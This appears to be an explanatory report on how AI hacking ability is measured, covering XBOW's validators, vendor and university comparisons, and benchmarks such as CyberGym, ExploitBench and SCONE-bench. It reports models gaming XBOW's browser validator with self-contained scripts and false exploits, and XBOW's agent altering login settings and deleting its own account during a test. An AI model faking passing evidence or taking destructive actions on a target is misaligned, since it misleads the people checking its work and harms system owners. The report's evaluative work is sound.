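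XBOW requires its agents to supply evidence that an ordinary program, which the company calls a validator, can check without AI. When an agent claims that it can run its own code in visitors' browsers, the validator opens the address the agent supplies in a browser and looks for a message box on the target site. When an agent claims to control a database, it must write one request that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. The validator sends both and times the replies. If the target's owner cooperates, XBOW can plant a random string in a protected file, and an agent that returns the string must have gained access.

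Models sometimes cheated. The browser check accepted addresses that contained their own script, and one model used this to make the message box appear without attacking the site. Checks that rely on random strings are harder to fake.

XBOW must also choose which errors its validators allow. To prove that an agent can read any file on a server, it could ask the agent for a request that returns one well-known file, but this would let some false reports through. It could instead require a script that fetches any file by name, but this would reject some real flaws that the agent cannot turn into such a script.

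Some common flaws, including the one in the lamp shop, can't be confirmed this way at all. A validator can confirm that a customer opened invoice 1042, but not that the shop meant to keep that invoice private. People can plant a secret in another user's account by hand, and XBOW's agent found a flaw in the project management program Redmine this way. By June 2026 XBOW was checking complex flaws of this sort against a generated description of how the application might be attacked (Ciccone, *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, 2026), which is weaker proof than a random string.

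In March 2026 Ziegler claimed "zero false positives" for the system. That spring, Carettoni and Trummer of the security consultancy Doyensec tested XBOW's product and Aikido's on two open-source web applications, which they picked at random from a list of 442, and checked every finding by hand. Aikido paid for the study, *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*. XBOW's product reported 32 vulnerabilities, one of them false, and Aikido's reported 51, two of them false. The reviewers also changed the severity of about a third of each product's real findings, mostly downwards.

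Both products had low false positive rates, but each missed dozens of real flaws, many of them minor. Aikido had 49 verified findings and XBOW had 31, which Aikido advertises as "58% more coverage". Aikido also mentions that the two lists had only three findings in common, so together the products found about 77 different flaws. Aikido therefore found at most 64% of the flaws present and XBOW at most 40%, and the true shares are lower if there were flaws that neither found. Aikido also says on its page that XBOW tests without seeing the code, but Carettoni and Trummer were able to upload source code to XBOW.

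XBOW's run on one of the applications took six days, with several restarts. Its agent changed the login settings and later deleted the account it was using, and the server stopped responding twice. The server was small, and XBOW's support staff had recommended giving the agent an administrator's account, which made such accidents more likely. Still, these problems weaken the company's advertised claim that it tests live systems safely.

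### Agents against professionals on a university network

In December 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues published a more independent comparison, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten professionals and several AI agents ran penetration tests on a large research university's computer science networks, which included about 8,000 machines. Nobody had planted any flaws. Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account, and the researchers counted up to ten hours of work. University staff knew about the test and helped fix the flaws that participants found.

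The researchers tested five existing harnesses and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a list of tasks and assigns them to other models, which can work in parallel. A separate part tries to reproduce each finding before the system submits it. When a model stops early, ARTEMIS summarises the work and starts a new session. It can therefore run for many hours, whereas OpenAI's coding agent Codex stopped in under 20 minutes.

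Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, plus points for how difficult it was to find and exploit. A critical flaw rated 3 for finding and 3 for exploitation was worth 14 points. If the participant confirmed the flaw but did not exploit it, they lost 0.6 points instead of gaining the 3 for exploitation, which left 10.4. This scoring system rewards technical skill more than an ordinary customer might, and the professional whose findings were most severe came fourth.

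These are some of the results from Lin and colleagues:

| Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS finished ahead of nine of the ten professionals when it used several models, and ahead of five when it used only GPT-5. Eight of the professionals submitted no invalid reports.

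The study's summary puts the cost of an agent at $18 an hour against $60 for a professional, but the $18 belongs to the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Checking adds to the bill. With the earlier section's invented price of $150 to check a report, and ten hours at these rates, a valid finding costs about $241 on average from the professionals, $249 from the second-placed agent and $305 from the cheap one. (This ignores severity, and a customer with cheaper checking would get a different order.)

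ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with tasks that needed a mouse and a screen. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. It once mistook a web server's "OK" response for a successful login when the server was only sending it back to the login page. But it also broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load the page.

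The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. This suggests that it had trouble noticing flaws rather than exploiting them.

The study tested ten people and scored one run per agent, too few for firm conclusions about rank. A normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks, and the university's staff let through actions they would normally have blocked. The researchers also had a stake in the result because they built the winning harness, and OpenAI gave the project an unrestricted gift. But they published ARTEMIS's code, so others can test it.

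### GPT-5 in August 2025

In the system card released with GPT-5, OpenAI rated the model's hacking skill about equal to that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3 on capture-the-flag tasks and could not complete any of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios unaided. OpenAI concluded that it did not reach the company's High threshold for cyber risk. Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, found it smarter than earlier models but not a dependable attack tool. The model sometimes identified the right path and then failed to take it.

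XBOW reported very different results on 15 August in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025). When the company replaced the mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models in its product with GPT-5, success on its internal tests rose from 55% to 79%, and the median number of steps to a working exploit fell from 24 to 17. At Black Hat the week before, XBOW had shown its agent attacking live HackerOne targets. When it repeated that run with GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many different targets in the same time.

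With the new agent, the false positive rate for flaws that let an attacker read files fell from 18% to zero, and the number of findings almost doubled. But for flaws that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, GPT-5 sometimes produced false exploits that got past XBOW's validator.

De Moor and Ziegler inferred that GPT-5 had a high level of hacking skill that OpenAI's tests had failed to bring out. The claim is about an *elicitation gap*, the score that a model gets with a strong harness minus the score that it gets with a plain one on the same tasks:

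elicitation gap = score with strong harness − score with plain harness

XBOW's figures measure the effect of changing the model while the harness stayed the same. GPT-5 scored 79% on the company's internal tests, 24 points above the 55% that other models scored in the same product. To measure the gap between its product and a simple harness, XBOW would also have had to run GPT-5 on those tests in a simple harness, and it published no such score. OpenAI has said that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks that August, but subtracting 27 from 79 would not measure the gap because the tasks were different.

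OpenAI and XBOW could both have been right, since GPT-5 and o3 may have performed equally well in OpenAI's tests while GPT-5 gained more from XBOW's product. De Moor and Ziegler plausibly attribute this to GPT-5's ability to write long, correct sequences of commands that explored a target and acted on what they found. Earlier reasoning models tended to think for a long time before they had looked at anything. The most useful missing number is o3's score inside XBOW's product. De Moor and Ziegler say only that they had little success with o3.

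XBOW also had a commercial reason to prefer its explanation. If the model alone produced the improvement, customers could rent GPT-5 from OpenAI and do without XBOW. The word "doubling" also calls for some caution, because a rise from 55% to 79% cuts failures by about half but does not double successes, and the live result was "nearly twice". Ziegler later wrote that GPT-5 had "more than doubled" performance on both benchmarks and live targets. XBOW published one comparison that suggests a bigger jump. In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities the old agent had found, while the old agent found only 23% of those the GPT-5 agent found.

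Lin and colleagues found better evidence of the gap on the university network, where they ran GPT-5 in five harnesses, two of which produced no findings. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler research harness, though chance may account for some of the difference. On Cybench, an academic set of capture-the-flag tasks, the same two harnesses scored 48.6% and 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of long work, which matters much less on a puzzle that involves one machine. A developer that relied on such puzzles could therefore see almost no gap and underestimate what the model would do on a real network.

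The harness also affected whether the models refused. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused to take part in the university test. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals.

Escape's *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* reports a larger effect on the same two applications as the Doyensec study. Claude Opus 4.8 alone found 7 flaws in one and 8 in the other, while Escape's product found 28 in each. Escape credits the harness for the whole difference, but its product uses different models for different steps, so the models differed too. Escape also sells the product and judged the findings itself.

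OpenAI's system card had already described the GPT-5 results as probable "lower bounds", because a better harness or better elicitation could raise them substantially, so XBOW did not show that OpenAI had made an error. But a lower bound is an awkward basis for deciding on safeguards. If the threshold were 50 points and a model scored 30 in a plain harness, the developer would need some reason to believe that a better harness would add fewer than 20 points. Attackers can build harnesses too, and they can start from ARTEMIS, which is public.

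### Later system cards and XBOW's comparisons in 2026

OpenAI's treatment of cyber risk became more cautious over the following months. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, and in March it applied similar safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). OpenAI reported testing GPT-5.5 on capture-the-flag tasks, a cyber range and CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting published flaws in web applications.

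Outside testers also put more effort into drawing out a model's ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests designed to do this. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges from Irregular's FrontierCyber suite and 7 of 11 long scenarios, and it found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI used a harness as strong as XBOW's in its own tests, or whether it used any seller's results in a rating.

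XBOW now regularly tests new models, and had early access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers January to July and compares those two with other models, including Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5. XBOW offers the results as a white paper, and its public announcement contains no scores. Ciccone writes that the early tests showed how well the models find flaws in source code, but argues that models alone give up too easily and that a business needs a system like XBOW's around them. Ziegler credits Opus 4.6 with a "healthy boost" but also gives no number, which makes these claims much harder to check than the GPT-5 announcement.

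Ziegler used XBOW's record to dispute the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which more than 100 experts concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks on their own. His main example is a 48-step chain in which XBOW's agent turned a minor flaw into a way to read a protected file one byte at a time. He concedes that the experts meant complete intrusions, in which an attacker enters a network, spreads through it and steals data, whereas XBOW works within limits agreed with the target's owner. AISI, which sells no penetration tests, produced stronger evidence for his view later in the year, when two OpenAI models broke its hardened but unmonitored range in every completed run.

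## Benchmarks that appear in both product launches and risk reports

Outsiders cannot check XBOW's percentages because they cannot rerun its internal tests. A public benchmark should avoid this problem, because anyone can run the same tasks on another model and compare the results. AI developers report scores on such benchmarks in system cards, where a high score indicates risk, and on launch pages, where it helps sell the product. A software company has also used one of these benchmarks, CyberGym, in its advertising.

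### How one CyberGym task runs

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video program FFmpeg. The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, took them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records which inputs crash them. OSS-Fuzz also checks later versions until the crash disappears, so the researchers could find the exact change that repaired each flaw and keep the versions of the program from just before and just after it. GPT-4.1 turned the programmers' notes on each repair into a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long.

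In the standard task, the model gets the description, the unrepaired source code and a runnable copy of the program, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The median codebase has about 387,000 lines. Human experts need about five hours to write such an input from a public report.

One task involves MNG, a file format for animated images. The task description includes the name of the function that reads MNG files and the condition that triggers the flaw, a "loop" block shorter than five bytes. An agent built on GPT-4.1 searched the code for that function, worked out the layout of a loop block and found a sample MNG file among the program's own test files. It then built a file with a block that was too short, but the program did not crash. After the agent added a zero byte, the program read past the end of its allocated memory and stopped with an error.

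The error appears reliably because the researchers built each program with sanitizers, which halt a program when it misuses memory. Like other tests of vulnerability reproduction, CyberGym counts an input only if it crashes the old version and not the repaired one, so some useful work gets no credit. In the Berkeley experiments, 759 inputs counted as failures because they crashed the repaired version. When the researchers investigated these inputs, they found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete repairs.

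Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score without extended reasoning, at 17.9%. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it. A full run without extended reasoning cost about $3,000 in model fees, which even a small security company can afford.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4.1 triggered only 3.5% of the flaws. The researchers still call the benchmark a "reliable proxy" for real-world ability, partly because GPT-5 also did better when both models searched 431 current projects for unknown vulnerabilities, finding 22 to GPT-4.1's seven. That is encouraging, but comparing two models is weak support for such a broad claim. The benchmark also covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so it would not include the lamp shop's missing check.

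### From research paper to advertisement

Wang and colleagues took the 22% as a sign of how much AI agents still could not do, but within months Anthropic was using CyberGym scores to show progress. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), which Anthropic published in October, presents better hacking skill as help for the people who repair software. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better at spotting security flaws* reported two of the results. Sonnet 4.5 found a new vulnerability about 5% of the time, against 2% for Sonnet 4, and repeated attempts found new vulnerabilities in more than a third of projects. A writer could truthfully cite "5%" to stress the model's limits or "more than a third" to stress its promise.

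As part of a risk assessment, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a CyberGym score of 83%, up from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. The result also appeared on the public page for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations the model to secure their software. *CyberGym Benchmark*, an online reference page, lists the Glasswing figures as 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6.

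In a product announcement in May, Microsoft said that MDASH, its system for finding vulnerabilities, had scored 88.45% on the benchmark, ahead of an unnamed second-place entry with 83.1%. *Project Glasswing*, a page from the same reference site, identifies that entry as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had published the 83.1% score a month earlier in an assessment of how dangerous its model was.

*CyberGym Benchmark* attributes MDASH's five-point lead to its harness, which assigns specialised jobs to several models and has them debate their findings. But MDASH and Mythos Preview differ in their models as well as their harnesses, so the comparison cannot show how much of the lead comes from the harness. The lead is also smaller than the effect of changing how the test is run. Epoch AI notes that a later system card put Opus 4.6 at 74%, about seven points above the figure on the Glasswing page.

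By June, LLM Stats, a website that ranks models, was also using CyberGym scores to recommend models to buyers. It named GPT-5.5 the best value, with a score of 81.8% and a price of $5 per million input tokens. The site listed seven results and marked all of them as self-reported and none as verified.

Claims without numbers also differ between documents. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it wrote on its launch page that the model had the "strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". In the system card, as quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model "we have evaluated on cyber tasks" and as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on tests of skills like exploit development. The two statements are compatible, but the claim made to customers covers models that Anthropic may never have tested and leaves out how small the improvement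 over Mythos Preview was.

### Who builds the tests and who runs them

Epoch AI's June analysis combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index, and its appendix describes each test. The tests' builders include universities, the UK's AISI, model developers and security companies. Only one test, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. It requires models to read reports about attackers and write rules for detecting them. Security companies also publish tests outside the index, such as Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, which runs every combination of model and harness three times on each challenge and counts the best result.

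| Benchmark | Built by | Who produced the scores | Known funding | Where scores appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | University researchers | Developers and others | – | System cards, public leaderboard |
| CVE-Bench | University researchers | OpenAI, for its own models | – | OpenAI's system cards |
| CyberGym | UC Berkeley | Wang and colleagues, then developers and vendors | Partly the US National Science Foundation | System cards, launch pages, Microsoft's advertising |
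| BountyBench | University researchers | Its builders | – | Research paper |
| ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd | Its builders, and Anthropic for Claude models | – | System cards, Bugcrowd's sales page |
| ExploitGym | UC Berkeley and three other research institutions, with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Anthropic, for Claude models | – | Anthropic's system cards |
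| SCONE-bench | Anthropic, with the research training programme MATS | Anthropic | Anthropic, at least in part | Anthropic's research posts |
| AISI's tasks and ranges | AISI | AISI | UK government | AISI's reports, system cards |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Irregular and developers | – | Launch posts and risk reports |
| Web Exploit | XBOW | XBOW | XBOW | XBOW's website |
| Cyber Model Arena | Wiz | Wiz | Wiz | Wiz's website |

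Developers often run the tests on their own models. This is sometimes unavoidable, as with Mythos Preview, which outsiders could not generally access. Anthropic ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's builders, who verified them. Verified results are much better evidence than an unverified score on a launch page, though the builders could check only the runs that Anthropic sent.

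Tests that share a benchmark's name can differ. CVE-Bench consists of 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities, and a model succeeds if its exploit achieves any of eight results, such as reading protected files. OpenAI runs only 34 of the 40 and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of infrastructure limits, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the system card. Scores from different setups may not be comparable, even if a website lists them side by side.

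XBOW's Web Exploit test is the hardest of these to check. It is a seller's private test, but it has become part of a public index of how dangerous models are. XBOW published its results as odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9, so a gain of ten percentage points looks like more than a doubling. Epoch AI converted the odds back into percentages but could not confirm any other details with XBOW.

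### Two saturated benchmarks

Cybench's 40 tasks were chosen in 2024 from four hacking contests for professionals to cover a wide range of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved about 36% of them with ten attempts at each. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% that autumn under the same rule. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 solved every task Anthropic ran, even when each attempt was scored separately. Mythos Preview did the same in April.

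Mythos Preview was much better than the other model at writing exploits for Firefox, but the two models' equal Cybench scores did not show this difference.

CyberGym saturated well below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest possible score. It suspects the real ceiling is lower because the instructions do not make clear that the model must use the flaw described. Anthropic found that the best models crashed the program more than 95% of the time when any flaw counted, so many of the remaining failures could be crashes caused by a different flaw. Part of the gap between scores of 83% and 88% could then reflect how a system interpreted its instructions rather than its hacking skill.

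GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% at reproducing known crashes, 1.3 points below Mythos Preview, or about 20 of the 1,507 tasks. On ExploitBench, which tests full exploits, Mythos Preview took complete control in 21 of 41 cases and GPT-5.5 in two. LLM Stats could reasonably recommend GPT-5.5 as the cheaper model for reproducing known crashes, but someone worried about attackers would have wrongly concluded from the same ranking that the two models were almost equally capable of full exploits.

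Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym, which lasted just over a year. The company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives saturation as the reason.

### New tests in the spring of 2026

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, its researchers knew of no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model. By 22 May there were two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic had published the code and data for SCONE-bench.

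Commercial interest contributed to both of the new benchmarks. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench. Brumley writes that people kept asking him whether Mythos Preview was the end of human security work or just hype, and that he wanted data to answer with. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes the other benchmark as a collaboration led by UC Berkeley. Security researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to it, and Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the tasks. The high prices and publicity that hacking skill attracts probably helped bring in this expertise much faster than a university could have alone.

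The new tests also give more detail than a pass or a fail. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and sorts 16 capabilities into five tiers. In the lowest tier, the model only reaches the faulty code. In the next, it causes a crash, which is where CyberGym stops. Higher tiers require the model to control memory inside V8's own sandbox and then outside it, and the top tier requires it to run any code. In May, most models never reached the top tier, so a test that counted only full exploits would have given them all zero. The tiers showed that some could control memory inside the sandbox, while others could do little more than cause crashes.

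Even with this careful scoring, Bugcrowd and Anthropic researchers describe the results differently. Bugcrowd calls GPT-5.5 the best public model and reports its full control of two vulnerabilities as a sign that public models had "crossed the line". Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that only Mythos Preview achieved full control in either standard setup. They mention what are evidently the same two successes separately, and note that these required a proprietary harness. Both accounts are defensible. Bugcrowd's shows what a determined user could get from GPT-5.5, while Cheng and colleagues' compares models under identical conditions, which also makes Anthropic's lead look larger.

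ExploitGym is broader, and in May it had 898 repaired flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and many ordinary programs. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws (about 17%), and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. A perfect score was not possible because some of the flaws cannot be turned into a full exploit. The benchmark's builders told Epoch AI that about 60% to 70% can. If 65% can, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

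By September the benchmark had 869 tasks, so a raw count from Anthropic's newer system card is not directly comparable with the count from May. Anthropic also reports in the card that the same model wrote each exploit and judged whether it used the intended flaw. Anthropic says experts' reviews of earlier attempts supported this kind of judging, but using a different model as judge would still remove an obvious reason for doubt.

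The harder tests soon stopped being hard. Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, or 54%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% before the end of the year. Mythos 5.1 is also close to the maximum score on Anthropic's Firefox test, where it wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5.

### Scores in dollars

Some benchmarks report success as a sum of money, which is easier for a buyer or a politician to understand than a capability tier. BountyBench takes 40 tasks from real projects where outsiders had reported a flaw, and values each flaw at the bounty paid for it. A security manager can read the total as the price of hiring outsiders to find the same flaws. The total is much less useful for estimating possible losses, because a bounty depends on the company's budget and rules as well as on the danger. A company might pay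 $500 for a report of a flaw that would have let a thief take $5 million.

SCONE-bench directly tests whether a model can steal cryptocurrency from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold it and pay it out automatically. The original set contains 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. The model reads a contract's code, looks for a flaw and writes an exploit that takes the money in a simulation on the tester's computer.

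In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could exploit $35 million worth of contracts, about $15 million more than the next-best model they tested. That run did not use the 405 contracts. It used 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, so that none of the models could have read about them in training. The total is

takings = sum over the 12 contracts of (cryptocurrency taken in the best of 8 attempts × its dollar price on the day of the real theft)

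Suppose a model fails seven times on one contract and on the eighth attempt takes 1,000 coins, which were worth $2,000 each on the day of the real theft. The contract adds $2 million to the total, the same as if all eight attempts had succeeded. As with pass@12, counting the best attempt is more useful for measuring danger than for informing a buyer, because a real thief could copy a public blockchain and rehearse until an exploit worked.

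The $35 million figure also depends heavily on which contracts were in the set. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and Cheng and colleagues attribute most of its lead to this. One contract can hold more money than several others combined, so a model could exploit one more contract than a rival and still take far less money.

The $35 million figure is an upper estimate of what a thief could earn from these contracts, because selling a large amount of a rarely traded coin would push down its price, and real thieves had already emptied the contracts. It is also roughly what the owners could have saved by running the model first and repairing what it found. But every contract in the set was known to be vulnerable. An owner who pays to inspect a sound contract saves nothing and may spend more money checking false reports.

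Cheng and colleagues also report that the amount of money Anthropic's newest models take has been doubling every 0.7 months. At that rate it would grow about 140,000-fold in a year, from $35 million to roughly $5 trillion. That cannot happen on a set of 12 contracts. Mythos Preview has already exploited all 12, so a later model can raise the total only by taking more money from each. A score in dollars can also saturate, but this is harder to notice because there is no 100% mark.

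The two versions of the test are easy to confuse, as Epoch AI's index does. Its appendix describes the set of 405 contracts but gives Mythos Preview 100% based on a remark about the set of 12, in which Anthropic said the model exploited every vulnerability tested.

### Training towards a score

AI developers, startups and benchmark builders all have little reason to want scores to rise slowly. A developer whose model comes second on a well-known benchmark may lose customers to the developer of the top model. Startups want a high score to show investors. Benchmark builders gain when famous companies use their benchmark, and Wang and colleagues mention that CyberGym appears in the system cards of Claude and of the Chinese models Kimi and GLM.

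CyberGym's tasks are also well suited to training. A program can check in seconds whether an input crashed the right version, so a developer can let a model try thousands of inputs and reward the ones that work. CyberGym uses 1,507 of the more than 13,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz has found, so a developer could train on thousands of very similar flaws without using any from the test.

Companies already sell training in the skills that ExploitBench measures, including Bugcrowd, which helped build the benchmark. Bugcrowd builds practice environments in which models find, exploit and repair real flaws, and says its customers include some of the leading AI developers. Its announcement of the benchmark also advertises the training: "ExploitBench shows the ladder. Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." There is no sign that its practice tasks include the benchmark's 41 flaws.

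The security startup Armadin says its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". But Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved only about half of CyberGym. Either Armadin's agents were far ahead of the best general models or the claim is exaggerated, and Axios gives no scores to show which. If the claim is right, four weeks of extra work were enough to saturate a benchmark that was still hard for the best general models.

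Wang and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the answers by comparing each model's score on flaws published before its training data ended with its score on later ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1's score fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but with only 142 later flaws the drop could be chance (p = 0.13 by one test and 0.11 by another). This is fairly good evidence that memorised answers were not a major factor in 2025. The comparison would not detect training on similar tasks, since a model that had practised on thousands of other OSS-Fuzz crashes should do equally well on old and new flaws.

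Training of this kind produces real skill, but perhaps a narrow one. The Berkeley experiments included three models that other researchers had trained specifically for SWE-bench, a well-known test of fixing ordinary software bugs. All three did well on it, but none scored above 2% on CyberGym. A model trained hard on CyberGym could similarly become excellent at crashing C programs without getting any better at breaking into websites. A customer with a large C codebase might be very happy with that model, but its score would mean little for a customer who runs a web shop.

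For a risk assessor, overestimating a model's hacking ability is a fairly safe mistake. It is worse when every new model scores close to the maximum, because the test can then no longer show that one of them is much more dangerous than the last.

Scores can also rise without targeted training. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 system card that it did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks, and attributes its skill to general improvement. Opus 5 still wrote 131 working exploits in the 250 Firefox attempts. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the training. But the explanation is plausible, because finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on reading and writing code, which developers have good reason to improve anyway.

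### The newest scores

Anthropic's latest launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, presents two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. The launch relies on Anthropic's own test, CVE Rediscovery. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the test's 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and that Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards turned off.

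This difference is 8.3 percentage points, or a relative increase of 10.2%. It is also a 44% cut in the share of flaws missed, from 18.7% to 10.4%. All three figures are correct, and a buyer who fears missed flaws has reason to prefer the 44% figure. None of them accounts for false positives.

Most customers cannot use the tested version directly. Anthropic's September system card for the previous pair of models gives no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1, because its safeguards consistently interrupted the tests and sent the requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 also redirects blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Large customers can still use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

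The score also does not help someone choose between developers. Pogorelec compares it only with another Claude model's score, so readers cannot compare the 89.6% with results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. GPT-6.2 Astra's best-known cyber result, its success on AISI's Zero Energy range, is of a different type. Anthropic cites an unnamed security firm, which found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. That comparison leaves out how many bugs the other models found and Mythos missed.

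Another concern with published flaws is that a model may recall them from training. The security company Endor Labs asks models to write secure code for real projects. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the project's own repair from training. That test is about repairing code, so it does not show how often Mythos 5.2 recognised a flaw in CVE Rediscovery. A separate score for flaws published after the model's training ended would help show this.

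## What commercial demand leaves unmeasured

CVE Rediscovery, CyberGym and ExploitBench all test how well AI can work with software flaws, which is only part of an attack. A gang that wants to extort a manufacturer has to choose the company, break in, move from machine to machine, avoid the people watching the network, and lock or steal something the company will pay to recover. Most buyers pay AI security companies to find flaws in the buyers' own code and systems, so few sponsors might fund tests of the other steps.

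### Stages of an attack

Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells cyber services, lists seven stages of an attack in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026): reconnaissance, initial access, a lasting foothold, theft of passwords, gaining higher privileges, movement to other machines, and the objective, which is typically control of the system that manages a company's accounts. The list leaves out how the attacker chooses a victim, avoids detection, and uses that control. The table below adds these and groups some of the other stages.

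| Stage | Tests that cover it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The tester chooses it for the model | Almost none |
| Entry through a software flaw | CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CVE-Bench, FrontierCyber | Good |
| Entry through a stolen password or a deceived employee | A few tests of phishing and similar tricks | Weak |
| Movement across a network | AISI's ranges, OpenAI's ranges, CyScenarioBench | Good, if nobody is defending |
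| Avoiding detection | Some of Irregular's tasks | Weak |
| Causing harm | SCONE-bench, for stolen cryptocurrency | Weak |

Passwords deserve more attention than they get. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites figures showing that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of the cases Palo Alto Networks investigated. Sanabria (2026) adds in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic criminals hardly need zero-days while years-old flaws still let them in. A model that writes persuasive emails could therefore help ordinary criminals more than one that exploits browser flaws.

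AI hacking benchmarks match commercial demand only loosely. Buyers pay mostly for finding flaws, but the benchmarks mostly measure exploiting them. Ease of testing explains what the benchmarks cover at least as well as demand does. A program can check in seconds whether an exploit retrieved a secret, but testing whether an AI can avoid detection requires a person or system trying to detect it.

### Networks with staff watching

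AISI's Zero Energy range is the most realistic public test of AI hacking against a well-secured network. According to Zorz, the simulated company has separate systems for its corporate, management and research accounts, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The model starts with a connection to the network but no company password, and must recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password.

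The simulated network had no security staff, and AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations use, and none of the old, forgotten equipment that real networks accumulate. These last two gaps make the result harder to apply to other companies, but they don't clearly make the range easier, since forgotten equipment usually helps an attacker.

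The lack of staff matters most for repeated attempts. Earlier, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt had a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve. That assumes failures cost nothing. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has an even chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. The chance of success over twelve attempts is

0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … + 0.45¹¹) ≈ 0.18

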